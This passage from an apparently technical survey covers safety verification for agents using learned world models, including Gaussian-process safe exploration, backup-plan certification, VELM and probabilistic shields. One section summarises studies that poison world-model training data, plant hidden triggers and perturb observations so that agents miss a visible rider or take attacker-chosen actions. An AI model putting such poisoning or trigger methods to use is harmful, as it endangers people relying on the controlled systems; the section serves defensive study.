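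On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the rollout's actual error. Given one task where the model fails and one where it doesn't, the signals ranked the pair correctly 87–89% of the time for ignored actions and 92–94% for diverging scenes. Ranking by the amount of motion alone was correct 80% and 93% of the time, so the signals added almost nothing for diverging scenes. Ranking by the number of training frames for each task was correct 60% and 53% of the time, little better than chance. This suggests that the total amount of data matters less than which situations it covers.

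They reduced the errors in two ways. The original training data contained far more frames for some tasks than for others, so they continued training with equal sampling from every task. All three warning signals fell, and the squared pixel error of rollouts fell by roughly 18%. They also collected 50 episodes for each of ten new tasks and trained the model further. One set of episodes came from an agent that sought out situations where the first warning signal was high, and the table compares this set with other sources of data. Rollout quality is in decibels relative to repeating the last frame, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1.

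| Extra data for the ten new tasks | Rollout quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent that does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Agent guided by the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The guided agent's data brought the planning score to about 90% of what expert or human data achieved. Random data improved the rollouts almost as much as the guided agent's data did, but planning scored lower than with no extra data. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but we would expect them if planning depends on the model's accuracy in the few situations that good plans pass through. Hansen and Wang note that nobody yet knows whether their findings hold for much larger models or for real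 robots.

### Deliberate interference

Gaps in the data cause unintended errors. An attacker can also create errors on purpose without changing the policy, even in situations where the developer has plenty of data.

An attacker can poison the data used to train a world model. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) altered a limited share of the data that a developer uses to update a world model. The agents then performed substantially worse on simulated control tasks, although the altered data stayed close to the originals and got past the defences they tested. *BadDreamer* (2026) applies poisoning to video models for driving. Wang and colleagues report that the poisoned model left a clearly visible rider out of its predictions. A driving component that learned from this model, using correct driving labels, then planned paths that did not avoid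 the rider. The test did not measure whether these paths led to collisions.

A world model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until a particular cue appears. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed only the world model and left the component that chooses actions as it was. Without the trigger, the agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance in simulation. When the trigger object came into view, they took actions the attacker had chosen, and some continued to do so after the object was gone. None of the defences the team tried removed the effect completely while preserving normal performance.

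Attackers can also alter what the agent observes while it runs, without touching the model or the policy. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests Dreamer-family agents against such attacks. Wang and colleagues report that small changes to the images pushed the agents' latents away from their normal values and made simulated control worse. They also describe an attack called BadWAM, which changed a robot's actions but left its predicted futures almost the same, so someone watching only the predictions would have seen little wrong.

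A proof about the policy alone would not reveal any of these attacks on the model or its inputs, because the policy still gives the same output for the same input. What P, M and C cover determines which of the other checks could reveal them.

| Interference | P: safe in the model | M: model close to reality | C: safe in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Not reliably, since P takes the model as given | Yes, if the test data are clean and cover the affected situations | Yes, if test runs reach those situations |
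| Hidden trigger | Not reliably, for the same reason | Only if the test data contain the trigger | Only if test runs contain the trigger |
| Altered observations | No, if P assumes correct observations | No, if M starts from the true state | Only if test runs include altered observations |

For the driving model, P can even become easier to prove, because a model that omits the rider also omits the collision.

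An average score on held-out data is an even poorer substitute for M when someone has chosen where to put the errors. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which researchers deliberately changed a model of a pole balanced on a cart. The change made planning with the model much worse without much reducing the model's fit to validation data. If the validation data come from the same poisoned source as the training data, they may even make the error look correct.

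Real trials have a similar weakness. Normally, 299 episodes without a failure would show that the failure rate is below 1%, but they cannot rule out failures caused by a trigger that appears in none of them. Developers can therefore benefit from checking where a model and its data came from, as well as how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues note that records of origin do not prevent an attack, but they make suspicious data easier to trace and remove.

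*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out that a poisoned model can generate many poisoned training runs and so contaminate policies that were never exposed to the original attack. A developer who replaces the model may therefore also have to retrain or recheck every policy that learned from it.

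## Proving a policy safe against every model the data allow

A planner can exploit a model's mistakes because it plans as if that one model were correct. The alternative is to keep every model that the data allow and prove that the policy is safe in all of them. For the braking vehicle, the engineer no longer has to decide whether full braking slows it by 6 m/s every second or by only 4, because the policy has to be safe at both values and at every value in between.

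Let *U* be the set of models the engineer keeps. The argument needs two claims. Coverage means that the real environment *f* belongs to *U* with probability at least 1 − δ. Robust safety means that for every model *h* in *U*, the loop *x*ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) stays within the safe states. If both claims are true, the policy is safe in the real environment with probability at least 1 − δ.

Robust safety does not involve *f*, so an engineer can settle it by computation, like P. Coverage takes the place of M. Establishing coverage requires both data and an assumption about how the environment behaves where there are no data.

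The table shows how much performance the braking vehicle loses with different sets of models. In each case the policy starts braking just early enough to stop 1 m from the wall under the worst model in the set.

| Decelerations in the set (m/s²) | Braking starts at | Gap left on a dry road |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 13 m | 1 m |
| 5.5 to 6 | 14.1 m | 2.1 m |
| 4 to 6 | 19 m | 7 m |
| 2 to 6 | 37 m | 25 m |

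If the set contains decelerations from 4 to 6 m/s², the vehicle is safe on the wet road but stops 7 m short of the wall on a dry one. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it still hits the wall at about 8.2 m/s. The robust safety proof is still valid, but coverage has failed because the set doesn't include the ice. A set that included a road with no grip would cover every case, but no braking policy could be proved safe against it. The engineer therefore wants a set as small as the data justify, which shrinks as more data arrive.

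For an MDP with finitely many states, the engineer can put an interval around each transition probability. A continuous system has infinitely many states, so the engineer needs a rule that bounds the error at states nobody has measured.

### Expanding a safe region as data arrive

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) takes its error bounds from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at every point. The engineer chooses a formula, the *kernel*, for how similar the values at two points should be, and the Gaussian process uses it to predict values at unmeasured points from the measured ones.

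Suppose the kernel is e^(−*r*²/2) for two points a distance *r* apart, and there is one measurement with a noise level of 0.1. At distance *r* from that measurement,

σ² = 1 − e^(−*r*²) / 1.01.

σ is about 0.1 at the measured point, 0.8 one unit away and almost 1 three units away, where the measurement provides almost no information.

The set *U* then contains every model whose prediction is within βσ(*x*, *a*) of μ(*x*, *a*) at every state and action. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a theorem which guarantees coverage, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

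β = *B* + 4*s*√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here *s* is a bound on the measurement noise, and γₙ is the most information that *n* measurements could give about the unknown function. *B* is a bound on how large and irregular that function can be, as measured by the kernel. The engineer has to supply *B*.

For robust safety they use a *Lyapunov function* *v*, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If every step of the loop lowers *v* throughout the region where *v*(*x*) ≤ *c*, the system never leaves that region and eventually settles at the target. (The function *c* − *v* is then a barrier function.) To show this for every model in *U*, the verifier checks that

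*v*(μ(*x*, *a*)) + *L*_vβσ(*x*, *a*) < *v*(*x*), with *a* = π(*x*),

where *L*_v is the most that *v* changes per unit of distance. This is the slack from the earlier section on model error, except that the fixed error δ has become βσ(*x*, *a*), which is small near data. The verifier checks a grid of states and adds a further margin for the states between grid points.

The method expands the safe region in a loop.

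1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data so far.
2. Adjust the policy, and find the largest *c* for which the check succeeds everywhere in the region.
3. List the state-action pairs in the region whose next state is also in the region for every model in *U*.
4. Choose the most uncertain pair on the list, drive the system to that state and try the action.
5. Record the result, let the policy take over again, and return to step 1.

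An exploratory action can be quite different from what the policy would do, but it is safe because the policy can recover from wherever the action leads. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the true safe region. They also proved that after finitely many measurements the method finds everything that an observer with almost perfect knowledge inside the region could have certified. The second result applies to an idealised version of the method, and the version they ran keeps only the safety guarantee.

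The method was tested on a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright with a weak motor. The starting model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was much larger but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

In the test, however, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value made learning slow. They point out that the check then holds with high probability at each state separately, whereas the proof requires it to hold at all states together. The method also requires a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is already safe for some states, and the grid limits it to systems with few state variables.

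### Keeping a backup plan

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) avoids the grid. At every step, its method checks only whether the system could still reach safety from its next state, instead of computing the whole safe region in advance.

The method works with any policy, including one that is still learning. When the policy proposes an action, an optimiser looks for a plan of *N* steps that begins with that action, satisfies every constraint and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller is known to be safe forever. If there is such a plan, the system takes the proposed action. If not, the optimiser looks for a plan that meets the same constraints and end condition but starts with a different action, as close as possible to the proposal, and the system takes that action instead.

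If the optimiser finds a plan at the start, it can find one at every later step. It can always take the previous step's plan, drop the first action and add one action from the simple controller at the end, and the resulting plan still leads to safety.

The planner uses a linear model whose one-step error lies in a set *W* with a stated probability. A feedback controller pulls the real state back towards the planned one. If the controller halves the deviation at each step and the model adds at most 5 cm of new error, the deviation never exceeds 10 cm. The real state then stays in a *tube* around the plan, so the planner only has to keep the plan at least 10 cm from every obstacle.

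Wabersich and colleagues tested this on a simulated car learning to follow a winding path on a narrow road. They built the model and the tube from 30 seconds of driving. To leave room for the tube, the planner had to treat the road as extending 0.87 m to each side of the centre instead of 1 m. The planner could also use only about 5 of the 6 m/s² of available braking, because the feedback controller might need the rest. For the vehicle at 12 m/s, that reserve alone would lengthen the planned stop from 12 m to about 14.5 m.

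The learning car left the road in many of its first 30 attempts without the backup plans, but stayed on it in all 30 with them. Over 100 repetitions, the car with backup plans learned slightly more slowly and ended up slightly worse at following the path.

The guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. The team set the tube's probability at 98% for each moment separately, so the chance of leaving the road at some point during a long drive could be much higher than 2%. The theorem also requires *W* to contain the error. That is doubtful in this test, because the team calculated *W* with a procedure for linear systems, which does not show that *W* contains the error for the nonlinear simulated car.

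### Verifying a controller in each new model

Both of these methods need some safe behaviour to start from. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) introduced VELM, which starts without any, so its first round of exploration may be unsafe. VELM then repeats the following steps.

1. Search for a formula, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines, that predicts the recorded transitions.
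2. Set ε to the formula's largest error on those recordings, and let the model predict every next state within ε of the formula's answer.
3. Train a neural-network policy in this model.
4. Train a simpler controller to imitate the network, and adjust it until a reachability tool proves it safe in the model for the whole task.
5. Run the network in the real environment. If any next state that the model allows lies outside the simpler controller's proven region, the simpler controller acts instead.
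6. Add the new recordings to the data, and look for a new formula if any transition fell outside the model's predictions.

The simpler controller is linear at each time step, which makes the proof in step 4 practical. Reachability analysis over long horizons also works better with a short formula than with a neural-network model, because the sets computed from the network tend to grow too fast.

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks, including a pendulum, car-following, driving round obstacles, three cart-and-pole tasks and a molecular network with seven state variables. They compared it with SPICE, an earlier method that checks each action a few steps ahead in a simplified neural-network model. VELM took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and almost none after the first, unprotected round. It also interfered less, overriding 12% of the policy's actions in the basic cart-and-pole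 task, compared with 81% for SPICE. VELM earned about as much reward as an algorithm with no safety constraints in every task except the molecular network, where it overrode 49% of actions.

VELM's proof is relative to the learned model. If the model's predictions always include the real next state, the system is safe for the whole task. If they miss it with probability at most *q* at each step, the system is safe after *t* steps with probability at least (1 − *q*)^*t*, so the guarantee weakens over time as it did for MDPs.

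VELM does not establish *q*. It fits the formula and sets ε on the same data, where errors tend to be smaller than on new data. Conformal calibration on held-out transitions would remove that bias, but each round's policy would still visit new states. The low violation counts suggest that ε was large enough in these ten tasks, most of which follow short equations of the kind VELM searches for.

### Errors that do not change from step to step

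VELM and the method of Wabersich and colleagues both allow the model error to change at every step, as does the margin in the first section. This is safe but often more cautious than necessary, because many errors come from a fixed fact that the engineer doesn't know.

Suppose a robot is repeatedly commanded to drive 1 m forward and 1 m back, and it travels between 0.9 and 1.1 m for each commanded metre. If this ratio is fixed, the robot returns to its starting point after every round trip, whatever the ratio is. If the proof lets the ratio change at every step, the robot could go 1.1 m forward and 0.9 m back each time, so the proof must allow for an error of 2 m after ten round trips.

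Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, avoid this waste by drawing complete models at random from the Gaussian process. Each sampled model keeps the same errors throughout a run. They draw enough models that, with high probability, at least one is within a small distance ε of the real dynamics everywhere. The planner looks for actions that are safe in every sampled model, with a margin around each predicted path for ε and for random noise. Only the error covered by this margin compounds from step to step. While the system runs, the method drops samples that are inconsistent with the observations.

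The number of samples needed can be very large. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being close enough, it takes about 4.6 million samples for a 99% chance of getting at least one that is. As ε shrinks, the required number grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. The team's comparison on a simulated car used up to 20 million samples.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) return to safe exploration in a second paper, *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed in their analysis that the system can reach any state chosen for measurement, which is hard to do when the dynamics are unknown. The new method, SageDynX, plans a path that is safe for every model in *U* and that reaches a very uncertain state in at least one of them. If the system gets there, it learns from the measurement, and if it ends up somewhere else, it learns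 from the deviation, which shows that the model was wrong along the way.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint during the run and finishes exploring in finite time without being reset. In simulation, SageDynX made a drone with six state variables trace a heart-shaped path and a car with four state variables follow a track. Its accumulated error relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two simpler methods, one that never gathered data and one that explored first and optimised afterwards.

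SageDynX still needs a safe set to start from, and it can't discover safe behaviour that it could reach only through behaviour that might be unsafe. If the Lipschitz constant *L* of the closed loop is above 1, the amount of data in the analysis grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

Two other recent methods require the engineer to provide less at the start. A filter based on a barrier function may have no action that is safe for every model in *U*, because the models still differ too much. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) makes the system explore in that case, and proves that with high probability a safe action becomes available before the system leaves the safe set. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts from a linear approximation good enough to design a stabilising controller, and learns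 the nonlinear remainder during operation.

### Where the bounds come from

One objection to all these methods is that they replace an unverified model with unverified bounds. Samari and colleagues sort guarantees derived from data into three groups, by whether they rely on random sampling, Lipschitz constants or known structure, such as linearity. All three require the engineer to know something that the data alone do not establish.

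Suppose an engineer measures the braking deceleration every 10 m along a road and gets 6 m/s² each time. If the deceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, it is at least 5.5 m/s² everywhere between the measurements, and the vehicle can start braking at 14.1 m. But a 3 m patch of ice between two measurements would violate this assumption without affecting the data. Measurements can show that a Lipschitz constant is too low, if two nearby values differ too much, but not that it is high enough.

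A Gaussian process has the same problem, but it is easier to overlook. With a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the engineer measured but not on the measured values. In the example above, σ is 0.8 one unit from the measurement whether the real function is smooth there or has a cliff. The formula for β doesn't use the measured values either. If *B* is too small or the kernel is too smooth, the error bounds still shrink as data arrive and can shrink around a wrong prediction.

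The stated confidence doesn't cover this risk. For Berkenkamp and colleagues and for SageDynX, δ is the chance of being misled by noisy measurements, assuming *B* and the kernel are right. Wabersich and colleagues instead treat the real system as a random draw from a *prior*, a distribution the engineer chose before seeing the data, so their 98% is only as reliable as that choice. They say that selecting the prior and the noise model needs care and is beyond the scope of their paper.

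Simulated tests reveal little about whether real dynamics are smooth, because the researchers write the simulated dynamics themselves and can choose smooth ones. The pendulum, the cars and the drone all follow short, smooth equations, but real dynamics can change abruptly, as when a gripper touches an object or a tyre reaches ice.

Even so, the robust approach is an improvement on a proof about a single model. A learned model is very unlikely to be exactly right, but a claim such as "this vehicle's brakes always achieve at least 4 m/s² on this road" could well be true. An engineer can also compare that claim with tyre data or the worst weather on record. Independent evidence for a value of *B* is much harder to find, because *B* depends on the kernel and has no direct physical meaning. A bound on a measurable quantity is therefore the better choice where the physics allows it.

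Some methods need no smoothness constants. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, draw starting states at random, record the run from each one and train a neural network on those runs to serve as a certificate. They then calculate an upper bound on the probability that the certificate fails for a new run. The bound holds even if the dynamics change abruptly, but only for new runs that start from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A rare patch of ice can still cause a crash, with a probability no higher than the bound. As with other direct tests of a policy, the engineer needs new runs whenever the policy changes, whereas an error set can be reused without them.

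## Shields computed from an estimated model

The backup plans of Wabersich and colleagues protect a system whatever its policy proposes, so nobody has to verify the policy. A *shield* does the same for an MDP with finitely many states. An algorithm computes in advance which actions are acceptable in each state, and the shield blocks the others while the system runs.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute the shield by solving a game in which the environment may do anything the engineer's model allows, however unlikely, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state.

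1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. Computing this shield took less than a second.

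A shield can be used with any policy. In one test, the policy was a neural network that played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without anyone having to analyse the network. The shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the game's simulator. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed while learning, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

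With a shield, P becomes a claim about every policy the shield permits. M becomes narrower, because the model has to be right only about what affects safety. The tank's shield needs no model of energy use, which is what the agent is learning to reduce. But the safety claim depends entirely on the part of the model that remains. If the tank behaves in a way the model rules out, this counts as a win for the system in the game, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable.

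Suppose the braking vehicle has a shield computed from the dry-road model and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. At 12 m/s it travels 1.2 m between decisions and needs 12 m to stop on a dry road, so the shield forbids coasting once the wall is 13.2 m away. On the wet road, any policy that approaches the wall at 12 m/s and brakes only when forced to will hit it at 6 to 7 m/s. If the reward favours arriving early, the agent will tend to learn to brake as late as the shield allows.

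### Allowing a limited risk

In many MDPs, almost every useful action has a small chance of leading to failure, and the shield described above would block all of these actions. Engineers therefore set a limit on the probability of failure, such as 10%.

Many shields apply the risk limit to one action at a time, allowing an action if the safest possible behaviour afterwards would keep the risk below a threshold. Safe behaviour therefore remains possible, but the policy may not follow it. Suppose an action has a 1% risk of immediate failure and otherwise leads to a state where the system could stay safe forever. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows this action at every step, and a policy that always takes it has a 39% risk of failing within 50 steps.

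Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of the usual kind can enforce an overall limit on the probability of failure without interfering with some safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot left or right, each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. When the robot chooses the fatal action on one side, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the other. Allowing the fatal action on both sides therefore permits the policy that always fails, while blocking it on either side interferes with a safe policy.

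Heck and colleagues respond with shields that decide which risky choices to allow while keeping the total risk within the limit. They tested these on a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, using an agent that ignored safety and failed 24% of the time. A shield that evaluated each action separately blocked nothing. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk reduced the failures to zero, but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. One of the new shields, built from logs of the agent's behaviour, allowed 66% and kept the risk at 20%. All of these shields assume that the engineer knows the MDP exactly.

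### What a clean record is worth

Most shielding methods assume that the safety-relevant probabilities are known, which *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a strong assumption. The simplest alternative is to estimate each probability by counting.

Suppose an action has been tried 100 times without a failure. Its estimated risk is zero, so a shield computed from the estimate allows it without limit. But an action with a true risk of 1% has a 37% chance of causing no failures in 100 trials.

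A *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives the range of risks that are compatible with the counts. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% interval is the risk *u* at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.025.

For 100 trials, *u* is about 3.6%. If the policy takes the action 50 times in a row, the risk could be as high as 84%. The table compares this with the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and also common in this research.

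| Trials without failure | Clopper–Pearson bound per step | Over 50 steps | Hoeffding bound per step | Over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 84% | 13.6% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 17% | 4.3% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 50% |

For an action that never fails, ten times as much data makes the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability ten times smaller, but the Hoeffding bound only about three times smaller. The choice of bound can therefore determine whether a shield is usable.

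A shield's guarantee depends on many estimates, and it requires every interval to contain the true value. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, the engineer can divide that 5% among the intervals. A grid of 225 states with five actions, where any state might follow any other, has about 253,000 possible transitions. Dividing the 5% among them raises the bound after 10,000 clean trials from 0.04% to 0.16%. The bound is only about four times higher, so the number of estimates matters much less than the amount of data behind each one.

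An *interval MDP* is an MDP with an interval for each transition probability. It is a type of *robust MDP*, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action may lie anywhere in a given set.

### A shield with a risk budget

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield from a robust MDP. They first calculate β(*s*), an upper bound on the probability of failure from state *s* if the agent acts as safely as it can and the transition probabilities are the worst the robust MDP allows. β is 1 for any state in which the system has already failed.

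The shield also keeps a *violation budget* *y*, the probability of failure that the agent may still risk. The budget starts at the overall limit *p*. At each step the agent chooses an action *a*, and every possible next state *s*′ receives a new budget *v*(*s*′). The shield allows the choice if *v*(*s*′) is at least β(*s*′) for every next state and

max Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) ≤ *y*,

where the maximum is over all the transition probabilities *T* in the set. The average budget can therefore never rise, even in the worst case. It starts at *p*, and every run that has failed has a budget of 1, so the probability of failure is at most *p*.

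Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 10% and the estimated risk of an action is between 1% and 4%. If the action doesn't fail, it leads to a state where the system could stay safe forever. The shield uses the upper bound of 4%, so the risk allowed after one use, *v*, has to satisfy 0.04 + 0.96*v* ≤ 0.10, which gives a maximum of 6.25%. After a second use, the maximum is 2.3%. This is less than the 4% risk of a third use, so the shield no longer allows the action outright, although the agent may still choose at random and take it with a probability of up to 59%. If the engineer knew that the true risk was 1%, the shield would allow ten uses. With a point estimate of zero, it would allow any number.

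Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is *sound*: if the true probabilities lie in the set, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit in the real MDP. They also prove that it is close to optimal for the robust MDP, meaning that for every safe policy, the shield permits one that earns almost as much reward. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because here the agent can divide the budget before it knows the outcome. In the coin example, it can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right before the toss. The version they tested spreads the spare budget evenly over the next states, a simpler rule that partly limits this freedom.

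The soundness guarantee holds for any number of samples, but the guarantee about reward in the real MDP needs far more data. One version bounds the lost reward, as a fraction of the whole range of possible total rewards, by roughly

γ^*T* + *T*η / (κ + *T*η),

for whichever number of steps *T* gives the smallest value. Here η is the largest total variation between the true transition probabilities and any others in the set, and κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety limit in the worst case. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 90%, which is almost no guarantee. Reducing it to 9% requires an η of about 0.00001.

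The experiments used three simulated environments, each in two variants.

| Environment | Safety requirement | Required probability | States the shield uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at or below 20 | 50% | 2,222 |
| Gridworld | Never touch a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Gridworld, variant | After touching a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more | 99% | 4,950 |
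| Pacman | Avoid the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Pacman, slippery | Avoid the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

The Pacman shield ignores the coins the agent collects because they don't affect the ghost. Including them would multiply the number of states by up to 2²⁸, or about 270 million.

The team drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and built the intervals with 95% confidence for the whole model. They compared the robust shields with one computed from the true probabilities and one computed from point estimates. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it whenever the team could compute them. At the smallest sample sizes, the team sometimes could not compute a robust shield, as in slippery Pacman, because the intervals were so wide that no policy was safe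 in the worst case. The robust shields greatly reduced rewards when data were scarce, but as the samples increased, the rewards approached those earned with the true probabilities.

Each safety measurement used 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a failure, so for the 99% requirement, the proof is much stronger evidence than the test.

### Learning the probabilities during training

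Drawing thousands of samples from every state requires a simulator that can start in any state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent always starts from the same state and collects data as it learns. The method updates the probability intervals and recomputes the shield after every 1,000 episodes.

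A shield can judge an action by either end of its risk interval. If the risk of failure is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses 10% and allows it. The robust shield is safer if the interval is right, but like the pessimistic planners described earlier, it can stop the agent from learning, because it blocks untried actions, whose intervals are very wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield and take a random action 5% of the time. This improved rewards in some environments, but it means the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

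They ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. One of these, gravity, rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A shield that used the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and the standard adaptive shield reduced it to about 4%. The adaptive shield was more cautious than necessary, and its policy earned a reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the policy whose shield used the true probabilities.

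The shield considers only a fixed number of future steps, and this number had a large effect in the same environment.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.4 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When it looked at least 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

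Robust shields did not always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found a mediocre route early and gathered more data about it than about the alternatives. The route therefore looked safer, and the shield kept the agent on it. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, although the shield's threshold was 5%. Usually no action in this task met the threshold, in which case the shield allowed the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

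Point estimates can also be too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues start their estimates from a prior equivalent to nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome. An untried action with one safe and one unsafe outcome therefore has an estimated risk of 50%, and after 100 safe trials the estimate is still 7.6%. This is probably why, in one environment, the agent using this estimator almost never left the area around its starting point.

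### Shields from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the engineer has only recordings of an earlier policy's behaviour. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from such data and uses it to restrict which policies the learner may produce. It combines the shield with a method that keeps the earlier policy's behaviour wherever data are scarce. That method alone assumes the earlier policy was safe. The shield removes the need for this assumption by also blocking the earlier policy's unsafe actions.

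The experiments covered four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs per experiment, and used Hoeffding intervals with 90% confidence for the whole model. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On the largest benchmark, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average score of the worst 1% of runs with the shield was higher than the average of all runs without it, at every dataset size.

Here too, the guarantee applies to one action at a time. With 90% confidence, each allowed action leaves the system able to stay within the risk threshold from that point on, but the shield does not count risks the policy has already taken. Because of this, the earlier policy with the shield applied did worse on some benchmarks as the dataset grew. The larger dataset narrowed the intervals, which let more of the policy's risky actions pass the fixed threshold.

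### What the guarantees assume

Counting can't show that an outcome is impossible. Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues therefore assume that the engineer knows the MDP's *graph*, meaning which transitions are possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested a version that assumes only a minimum probability for every possible transition. If the lower bounds for the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus that minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome to be possible.

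Suppose the minimum probability is 1% and an action has always led to the same state. With a single 95% interval, 368 trials are enough to conclude that no other outcome is possible. If the action actually has a 0.1% risk of failure, there is a 69% chance that 368 trials will include no failures. The shield will then treat failure as impossible, however often the policy takes the action. Data can refute a minimum probability but not confirm it, as with the smoothness bounds in the previous section.

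The source of the samples matters as much as their number. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled from a simulator and tested the agent in that same simulator. If an engineer samples from a simulator of a real machine, the intervals describe the simulator, and the engineer still has to establish M. Sampling the machine itself means trying dangerous actions in dangerous states, such as driving the braking vehicle straight at a wall from a few centimetres away. For that vehicle, 10,000 trials of both actions in each of the 15,600 grid cells would take about a year of continuous driving.

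The intervals also assume that the trials are independent and the probabilities stay the same. An interval from ten thousand trials on a dry road therefore doesn't apply to a wet road unless the state includes the road surface.

All of these shields need a finite list of states. Dividing distance and speed into cells produces one, but the vehicle's next state depends on where it is within its cell, so a cell has no single set of transition probabilities to estimate. The Gaussian-process methods in the previous section avoid this problem by assuming smoothness. No one can list the states of a robot that relies on cameras. Some shields instead look ahead in a learned latent model, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that these generally lack finite-sample guarantees.

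## Safety filters on the internal states of a world model

A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones, usually with actions from a backup policy. For robots that rely on cameras, researchers have built safety filters that work on the latents of a world model instead of a list of states.

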